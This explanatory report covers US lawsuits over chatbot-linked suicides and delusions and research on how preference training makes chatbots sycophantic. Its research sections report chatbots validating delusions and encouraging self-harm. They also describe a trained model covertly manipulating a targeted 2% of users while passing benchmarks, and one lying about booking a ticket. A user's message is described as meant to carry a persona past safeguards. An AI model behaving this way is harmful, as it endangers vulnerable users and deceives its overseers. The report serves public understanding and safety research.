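# Chatbot harm to minors and vulnerable users, and scrutiny of how AI models are trained and tested

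## The deaths, the lawsuits and the question they raise

Families, injured users and state governments in the United States have sued the makers of AI chatbots over suicides, delusions and violence that followed conversations with the chatbots. The litigation began in 2024 with a suit against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. The largest group of cases now concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

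Character.AI is a companion chatbot, built for ongoing social or emotional conversation with invented characters. ChatGPT is a general assistant that people use for anything from homework to programming, and some also use it for company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A dispute about how ChatGPT answered a teenager could therefore end with a change to the app, such as an age check, or it could bring scrutiny to how OpenAI trains and tests its models. It might even lead legislators to impose testing duties on frontier developers in general.

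Most of what the public knows about the individual cases comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers and from complaints, the court filings that set out the plaintiffs' claims. The lawyers chose which messages to quote. A conversation that came before a death also did not necessarily cause it.

### What a chatbot consists of

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that reads text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It adds that piece, reads the longer text and calculates again. The developer first trains the model on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. At this stage the model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it has no consistent way of responding to users, including those who mention suicide.

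Those come mostly from post-training, a second round in which the developer gives the model examples of good conversations and has people or other models score its replies. The developer then adjusts the numbers again to make the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A chatbot's warmth and readiness to agree come largely from this stage. Nobody writes the chatbot's replies for it. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, contrasting this with ordinary software. A character in a video game speaks a line because a person programmed it in, he says, whereas developers of a language model do not know precisely why it chooses one word over another.

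The company puts several layers around the trained model. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users normally do not see it. Filters are separate programs that scan messages for signs of danger, such as self-harm, and then block a reply, show a crisis line number or alert staff. The app is everything else a customer deals with, including accounts, age limits, parental controls and, in ChatGPT, a memory that carries personal details from one conversation into the next.

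Character.AI shows how the layers combine. A user can create a Character by typing in a name, a description and a definition, and then talk to it as if to a separate person. But Characters rely mainly on the company's own programming and training data, according to the allegations summarised in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), so the many personas share one underlying model.

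A product fix changes the product around the model but leaves the model's training alone. Examples include age checks, parental controls, new filters and on-screen warnings. The alternatives are to train the model differently or to change what the developer has to find out about it through testing before release. A company can often make a product fix quickly, and an outsider can often see it by opening the app. To verify a change in training, an outsider needs the developer's records, or at least enough access to the model to test it. These categories are not perfectly separate, since a new system prompt can alter a model's behaviour without any training, and a company can test a finished product, filters included, as well as the model alone. Still, most of what plaintiffs, regulators and legislators have asked for can be sorted this way.

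### The first cases

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mainly with Characters based on figures from *Game of Thrones*, and also with one that posed as a licensed therapist. His mother, Megan Garcia, submitted some of the exchanges to the court, including romantic and sexual ones. She alleges that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room and left the school's junior varsity basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and attributed his problems to social media. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the Characters. (The court's order misprints the year as 2025; the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user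 suicides* gives 2024.) Garcia says she discovered the relationship only after his death.

Garcia sued in October 2024, in what her lawyers call the first wrongful-death suit of its kind against an AI company in the United States. The Character.AI app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. In May 2025 the judge allowed the central claims to proceed, assuming Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do at that early stage. Character.AI has since settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

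In September 2024, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, was asking ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, and a little later about university admissions and the driving rules for teenagers. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and feeling nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. His parents allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT answered with sympathy and open-ended questions, and never directed him elsewhere. They allege that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, while messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26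 August. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death.

Part of the Raines' case concerns OpenAI's written rules for how its models behave. They allege that in May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model their son used, OpenAI replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to give users room "to feel heard and understood" and to stay in the conversation. In February 2025, they say, the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked only for extra care. By the Raines' own account, OpenAI kept an instruction against encouraging or enabling self-harm, so the dispute is partly about whether a model can follow that instruction while also staying in the conversation. Rules of this kind guide post-training, so the allegation concerns the model itself. An age check would have kept some users away from the model's behaviour but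 would not have changed it.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which filed them with the Social Media Victims Law Center, named four users who had died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, 17, of Georgia; Zane Shamblin, 23, of Texas; Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida; and Joe Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon. Three other users survived and sued over delusions and other psychological harm. They were Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario, Hannah Madden, a 32-year-old from North Carolina, and Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin. According to their lawyers, all seven had started with ordinary requests, such as for help with schoolwork or writing, recipes or spiritual guidance.

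One of the November plaintiffs' main allegations is that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a single week to release the model on 13 May 2024, ahead of a competing product from Google. If they can prove this, the fault lies in OpenAI's decision that the model was ready, which it made before any of these users had used it.

### Harm to others, and a later death

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old man in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, which administers her estate, sued OpenAI that December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's paranoid belief that people around him, including his mother, were conspiring against him. The claim for Adams differs from the others because she was not the one talking to the chatbot. She had not accepted any terms of use, and a warning on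 Soelberg's screen would not have reached her. The National Law Review notes another suit that extends this idea beyond the user's family, in which a plaintiff in Florida has sued OpenAI on behalf of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. According to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT began acting as a philosophical mentor and brought up dark existential ideas he had not asked about. In late March he began to express suicidal thoughts. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended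 the conversation nor alerted anyone, and that on 22 April it helped him arrange for posts to appear after his death.

Tech Justice Law (2026), formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, filed the family's suit in October with the Social Media Victims Law Center. It describes Mathias as healthy, with no history of mental illness, and says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. This description comes from one side's lawyers, and it is hard to establish after a death that there were no such problems. Still, if the description is broadly right, his case is a problem for any safeguard that depends on knowing in advance who is at risk, and much of the conversation at issue was, on its face, a boy asking about Stoicism.

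### From one suit to thirty-three

Eight days after filing the seven November cases, the lawyers asked California's courts to assign them and the Raines' case to a single judge. Under this procedure, called coordination, each family keeps its own claim, but the judge manages the exchange of evidence and decides the legal questions the cases share. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it.

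On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed to coordinate the suits (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). By then there were four more, including First County Bank's, and the order covered twelve. He left out a thirteenth because he had no sign that its lawyers had given proper notice. The proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), is in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's October suits were due to join it, including those of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal reported a total of 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman.

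The number of coordinated cases nearly tripled in ten months, partly because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, which gives California's courts authority over it wherever the user lived. Families from Texas, Ontario and Lebanon are therefore in the same proceeding. The filings were also organised. The same two groups filed seven of the first eight cases, one of them had helped prepare the eighth, and they told the court that they were looking into dozens more claims.

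For these reasons the count is a poor measure of how often chatbots do harm. In the same petition the lawyers cited OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Among so many users, many will be in crisis in any given week whatever a chatbot writes to them, and some would have died even if they had never used one. We cannot tell from 33 lawsuits how many conversations made a crisis worse or how many made one better. But the lawsuits have put a large set of similar allegations against one company before one judge, who can require it to answer them together.

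The lawyers argued for coordination by stressing how much the cases had in common. The first eight all involved GPT-4o and concerned deaths and injuries from April 2025 onwards. OpenAI released an unusually flattering update to GPT-4o late that month and withdrew it within days, though Adam Raine had died two weeks earlier. The later suits may not all involve the same model. Tech Justice Law dates Mathias Habib's decisive conversations to the three months before his death, nearly two years after GPT-4o came out. If the newer cases involve newer models, the plaintiffs will find it harder to blame a single defective product, but they might be able to argue that the problem outlasted GPT-4o.

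### Who counts as vulnerable

Six of the first eight coordinated cases concern adults, although public debate about chatbots has centred on children. Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey were the only minors, so even a perfect age check would not have helped the other six.

A minor is a person under 18, though companies may struggle to find out which users are minors. The term "vulnerable user" has no such clear boundary. It clearly includes the plaintiff in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, who has bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it. But the November 2025 plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT drove people to delusions and suicide even when they had no earlier mental health problems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Faces 7 Lawsuits Claiming ChatGPT Drove People to Suicide, Delusions* (2025). If they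 are right, a person can become vulnerable during a conversation, and a questionnaire at sign-up would miss it.

The lawsuits also involve people whose vulnerability was not related to mental health. The parents in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. The pastor in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* alleges that bad medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. These two were vulnerable because they were physically ill and willing to believe the chatbot's answers. A definition of vulnerability that covered all of these cases would include most people at some point in their lives.

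A company therefore cannot identify vulnerable adults when they sign up. It has to infer their state from what they write throughout the conversation. A filter can do some of this for users of any age, so the adult cases alone do not prove that only retraining will help. But the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline and that nothing stopped the conversation. A filter for explicit talk of self-harm may also miss the danger in a discussion of Stoic philosophy, or in a delusion that the user presents as a discovery. In such cases, protection has to come largely from how the model is trained to respond.

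### The app or the model

Some of the defects the plaintiffs allege lie in the app and others in the model. In the petition that the Superior Court of California granted, their lawyers objected to ChatGPT's persistent memory and round-the-clock availability, which are features of the app that OpenAI could limit without changing the model. They also objected to its human-like mannerisms and its "heightened sycophancy", meaning a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' own good. Those are mostly products of post-training. The push to keep a conversation going could come from either the app or the model. The courts will decide whether any of this is a design defect, which in law means a flaw in a product's plan and so in every copy. OpenAI's first answer is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

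One possible outcome is product fixes, such as age checks, parental controls, better filters and perhaps a limit on memory for younger users. These could prevent some deaths, and a company can promise them in a settlement without showing anyone how it built the model. The Raines ask for damages and for an order compelling "safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users", which a judge could read as requiring only these fixes. The other possible outcome is scrutiny of the model itself. OpenAI would then have to explain what its post-training rewarded, what its tests measured and why it judged GPT-4o ready for release.

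A general assistant makes the second outcome more likely, and more damaging for its maker. The owner of a companion app can close it to minors or drop the romantic personas, and the change affects only that app. OpenAI has no separate companionship product to withdraw. According to the plaintiffs, the same system that helped Adam Raine with geometry later discussed suicide with him, and changing how the model is trained to respond to distress may affect its answers to everyone else. A lawyer's questions about how OpenAI tested the model for conversations about suicide can also lead to questions about the rest of its testing. The November plaintiffs argue that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o, and they cite an admission by its preparedness team that the process was "squeezed". That team mainly assesses models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

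State attorneys general have begun to combine claims about chatbot harm with claims about how AI models are developed and tested. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight state suits filed on 14 October 2026 that cover both harm to children and the danger of "rogue" AI agents, programs that act on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Iowa's suit includes a separate count over how OpenAI tests such agents. A month later, California's attorney general accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

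## How training can make a chatbot validate a user in crisis

Developers have no formula for a good reply to a frightened or suicidal person, so in post-training they rely on judgements about which replies are better. If those judgements even slightly favour replies that agree with the user, training can amplify that preference in the model. Researchers understand this mechanism fairly well, but they know much less about how months of conversation with an agreeable model affect a person.

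### From preferences to a reward

Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that works by scoring replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a score for ChatGPT's models that combines several reward signals. These cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it.

People cannot rate every reply, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that each reply has a hidden score and that the rater's choice depends on the gap between the two scores:

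P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, y₁ and y₂ are the two replies, and r(x, y) is the score of reply y. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the gap into a probability. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the better reply 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The developer then looks for the scores that best fit the raters' actual choices, by minimising this loss:

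L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ) ]

The rater preferred y₊ and rejected y₋, and E is the average over all the comparisons. A comparison's loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred reply one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected reply one point higher. The formula has no term for the rater's reasons, so training raises the preferred reply's score in the same way whether the rater chose it for being true or for being flattering.

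The developer now trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as follows (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The symbol π stands for the model in training, as a set of probabilities over possible replies, and π₀ for the starting model. E is now the average over replies that π writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over those same replies. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. A larger β makes drifting cheaper and so puts more pressure on the model to score well. (Many papers use β for the weight on the penalty itself, which reverses its meaning.)

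In the exact solution to this objective, each reply's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For example, a starting model might endorse a user's false belief 20% of the time and correct it 80% of the time. If the reward model scores endorsement one point higher, the trained model endorses the belief 40% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 2, and 83% when β is 3. The penalty slows good and bad changes equally. If the starting model almost never endorses the belief, training has little to amplify.

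### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A man tells a chatbot that his family is plotting against him. Reply A takes his fear seriously but says that what he has described does not show a plot. Reply B agrees that it all looks suspicious. Say that A has a quality of 0.9 and would get an approval of 0.4 from the user, while B has a quality of 0.5 and an approval of 0.95. The developer combines them with a weight w on approval:

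score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

A then scores 0.9 − 0.5w and B scores 0.5 + 0.45w. The scores are equal when w is 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. At a weight of 0.4, A still leads 0.70 to 0.68. At 0.5, B leads 0.725 to 0.65.

The only change in this example was that the developer gave users' approval a bit more weight, which might look like an improvement on most other prompts. Nobody decided to encourage paranoia. In real training, the model would write replies like B more and more often as the weight rose, rather than switching abruptly from A to B at 0.42, because the scores are almost equal near that point and the penalty matters more. Real developers also can't score quality separately, because their ratings and tests mix it with approval to an unknown degree.

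In a crisis, supporting a user and agreeing with them are especially hard to separate, because warmth is part of a good reply. A therapist will usually acknowledge a suicidal person's pain, but it would be a mistake to go on to endorse the belief that death is the answer, or to help with the plan. A rater who rewards the acknowledgment may also reward the endorsement or the help if it comes in the same gentle tone.

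### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor replies that agree with the user over factual ones. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

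On the remaining prompts, the reward favoured correcting the user. The researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward. With more replies to choose from, the model agreed with users more on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less on prompts where it favoured correction. Preference training therefore does not have to produce sycophancy, and the outcome depends on what the raters rewarded for that sort of prompt. All of these questions had a known right answer, though, and a reward model probably has less basis for judging replies when a user describes a marriage or a feeling of hopelessness.

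Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing reply can feel more supportive, even to a rater who does not share the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, but they did not test this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings in a chat app are especially prone to the bias, because users rate replies to their own prompts.

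### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, by the company's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it started returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

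The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is close to what happens in the illustration when w rises, but the company had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

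OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Its standard evaluations of behaviour looked good, and its safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. The company then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was a poor check on sycophancy because it measured much the same approval that the new signal had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

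The April update cannot explain Adam Raine's death, which came two weeks before its release. It can explain little in the other cases, because it was fully in place for only about three days and most of the plaintiffs describe weeks or months of conversation. OpenAI responded by restoring the previous version, which was probably the one Adam had been using shortly before he died. If the plaintiffs are right about that version, the rollback returned users to a model that was already dangerous for some of them, and the April update's more obvious sycophancy made that model look normal by comparison.

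Still, the episode is useful evidence about training because it involved a real product, and few laboratory experiments come close to those conditions. A developer changed its chatbot's reward signals along with a few other things, and within days the chatbot, which had hundreds of millions of users, had become noticeably more sycophantic.

### Training directly on users' approval

Some researchers had anticipated the trouble with thumbs-up ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence, and gave high ratings to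 replies that supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them.

In that version every user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made most of the simulated users reward good advice and only 2% reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to identify the 2% from background information it had about each user. It encouraged harmful behaviour in them and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. Most of their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even without such hints.

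Training can teach a chatbot to behave worse towards vulnerable users when it detects certain cues in what they write. Ordinary testing may not reveal this. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model.

Williams and colleagues also tried to fix the problem during training. Adding conventional safety examples had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In another, the chatbot had learned to lie about having booked a ticket. The filter stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

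The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to give harmful replies high ratings. Similar training also led Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, to behave harmfully, but these models are all small by current standards. The study shows what training on approval can do if some users reward harmful replies, but it did not measure how many real users do so or how much weight any company has given their feedback.

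### What agreeable replies do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how sycophancy affects people. It first compared 11 widely used models with human advice-givers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

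The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the one closest to normal use, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and they were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. The effects varied little with personality or demographics, so they were not confined to an obviously vulnerable group.

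The researchers assigned participants to the two versions at random, so the difference in replies caused the difference in attitudes. But the outcomes were mild, and "dependence" means a stated intention to return after a single conversation. The experiment also compared two extremes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. A comparison with an even-handed chatbot might have shown a smaller difference. Both chatbots were GPT-4o with different system prompts, so the experiment did not test the effect of training.

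OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best trial of how chatbot use affects people over several weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less with other people and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

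This result does not establish that heavy use harms people, because the researchers did not control how much time anyone spent beyond the daily minimum. Someone who was becoming lonelier for other reasons might have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness at the beginning was by far the best predictor of loneliness at the end.

The randomised comparisons are less alarming. After Fang and colleagues allowed for time spent, participants using the engaging voice showed slightly less emotional dependence than those using text, although this advantage faded with heavier use. Participants assigned personal conversations were a little lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. So a warmer manner did not simply produce more dependence. However, the average participant used the chatbot for just over five minutes a day, and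 the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about use as heavy as Adam Raine's parents describe.

### Delusions over long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on severe cases. The researchers obtained chat logs, many of them through a support group, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of the 19 died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked samples by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, such as telling users that their ideas had historic importance.

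The researchers read every message that the labelling model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings after about 66% of these messages, which the researchers considered appropriate. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only 56%, and after about 10% they encouraged self-harm or made it easier. They did worse when users talked about hurting someone else, discouraging violence after about 17% of 82 such messages. The paper gives two different figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% in one place and a third in another.

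These figures come from people who already believed a chatbot had harmed them, so they don't measure how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users in general. The researchers also had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot for just as long and stayed well. But the logs include real conversations in which a deployed chatbot encouraged a person who was thinking about suicide, so the evidence of this behavior is not limited to simulations and lawyers' excerpts.

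In a companion study, *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) asked whether users or chatbots were driving the delusions. They labelled whether each message in 19 people's logs endorsed a delusion, then modelled how each endorsement changed the odds of later ones. An endorsement immediately raised those odds, but the effect faded with each turn. If new endorsements came before the earlier effects had faded, the effects added up.

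The researchers estimated this influence between user and chatbot in both directions, and from each one's earlier messages to their later ones. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved within about half a turn. A chatbot's message had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on the user. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, and for about a quarter of chatbot messages it raised the odds more than sevenfold.

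Sycophancy, the usual explanation, accounts for a chatbot agreeing when a user says he has discovered a new physics, but it explains less well why the chatbot keeps building on the idea after the user has moved on or begun to doubt it. A language model continues the text it is given, and after a few hundred messages much of that text is its own earlier replies. If those replies endorsed a delusion, the most natural continuation may be to endorse it again. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover from a bad reply as well as avoid one, which requires multi-turn tests.

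In the study, a statistical model that included the chatbots' influence on users fitted the logs much better than one that left it out, so the chatbots' messages helped to predict what users wrote next. This does not prove that the chatbots made anyone's delusions worse, because something the researchers could not observe, such as a worsening illness or several nights without sleep, might have affected the whole conversation. Only an experiment could rule this out, and no ethics board would let researchers try to induce delusions.

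Simulation avoids that problem but is less realistic. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tracked delusion-related language over many turns, using simulated users based on the posting histories of real Reddit users. When the researchers made the chatbot's replies depend on a running score of how delusional the user's language had become, delusion-related language escalated much less. The information a model has about the state of the conversation may therefore matter a good deal.

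### Training, deployment and the user's own illness

Training is one possible cause of these harms, and role-play is another. On Character.AI, users write the personas, and a model that stays in character as a lover or a therapist is doing what the product was designed to do. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, one person began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. Post-training affects how readily a model goes along with such requests, but a reward that favors sycophancy isn't needed to explain these cases.

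ChatGPT's memory and long conversations may also contribute. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but says it has no evidence of a general effect. In the chat logs, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to become romantic.

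The most serious rival explanation is that many of these people would have become ill anyway. People have long built delusions around technology such as radio and television, without anyone concluding that the technology caused the illness. Mehta and colleagues also point out that contradicting a deluded person often fails. A chatbot that challenged every false belief might not have done much better, and a chatbot's reply should be compared with the best reply available. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses for their participants. They do cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part, but prior illness is hardest to rule out in people already in psychiatric care.

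Prior illness and a badly trained chatbot can both be causes. A person with a tendency to paranoia may stay well for years and then deteriorate while talking every night to a chatbot that agrees with him. Different replies might have helped him even though he was already vulnerable. The 19 logs are consistent with this, but they cannot show how often it happens.

What the evidence establishes about training gets weaker as the harm gets worse. There is good reason to believe that preference training can make a model more sycophantic. The mathematics predicts it under conditions that researchers have found in actual reward models, small models trained on simulated approval have behaved accordingly, and OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its own update. There is also randomised evidence that sycophantic replies worsen people's judgement about everyday conflicts. For delusions and suicide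 there are only correlations and individual histories, which leave the contribution of training uncertain. (What a plaintiff must prove about a particular death is a separate, legal question.)

Sycophancy depends on a model's instructions as well as its training. Cheng and colleagues produced a flattering adviser and a critical one from the same trained model by changing only its instructions, and OpenAI used a new system prompt to reduce the April update's sycophancy before it could restore the old model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the episode, promised changes to both training and system prompts. Training sets a model's default behaviour, and deployment can make it more or less sycophantic. A successful product fix therefore doesn't prove that the training was sound. An instruction that works in a short exchange may also stop working in a long one, once thousands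 of words of earlier conversation influence the model in the opposite direction.

Developers could separate the two causes more cleanly than outside researchers can. OpenAI says it tests many adjustments to its training individually before combining them into an update. It could give the same system prompt to two versions of GPT-4o, one trained with the thumbs-up signal and one without, and run both through the same long simulated conversations with a user in crisis. Any consistent difference between them would be due to training, and no real user would be at risk. OpenAI's account of the April update includes no such results.

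## What companies changed and what their tests catch

Most of the changes companies made after the deaths are product fixes. OpenAI also retrained its models to respond better to people in distress and has since published test scores for new models. The scores rose sharply at first, then went both up and down. OpenAI designed and ran nearly all of these tests itself, so it matters which failures they can detect.

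### Separating minors from adults

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its Characters. An effective ban would have kept Sewell Setzer out of the conversations his mother sued over. The ban did not change the underlying model, which adults could still use. It also works only if the company can identify which users are under 18.

OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT but tries to identify them. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and patterns of use over time. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections. An adult who is mistakenly given those protections can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification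 company.

The age-detection system can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and did not want to hand over personal information to get out.

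Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the system also misplaces 5% of adults. (Both numbers are invented.) At a 12% miss rate, 12 minors get the adult version. The teen version contains 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of its users are adults. OpenAI could catch more of the 12 by lowering the threshold for treating an account as a minor's, but more adults would then have to prove their age. That is probably worthwhile, because a misplaced adult loses some features while a misplaced minor loses every protection meant for minors. The age estimates also change over time, so OpenAI may move an account into the teen version long after its owner signed up.

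Since August 2026 that version has been a separate product, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It limits sexual and graphic content, reminds users to take breaks and labels ChatGPT as an AI. Under OpenAI's stricter rules for this version, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI gave the model extra safety training to follow rules of this kind. ChatGPT for Teens therefore relies on the age estimate to decide who gets the stricter behaviour and on post-training to produce it.

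Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and control its memory. But they have to know about the account first, and Megan Garcia says she learned of her son's relationship with a chatbot only after he died. Parents do not see conversations by default, but in rare cases OpenAI may notify them if its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. In August 2026 it added notifications about eating disorders. The announcement contains no figures on how many parents link accounts or how often a notification leads to help.

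### Detecting a crisis

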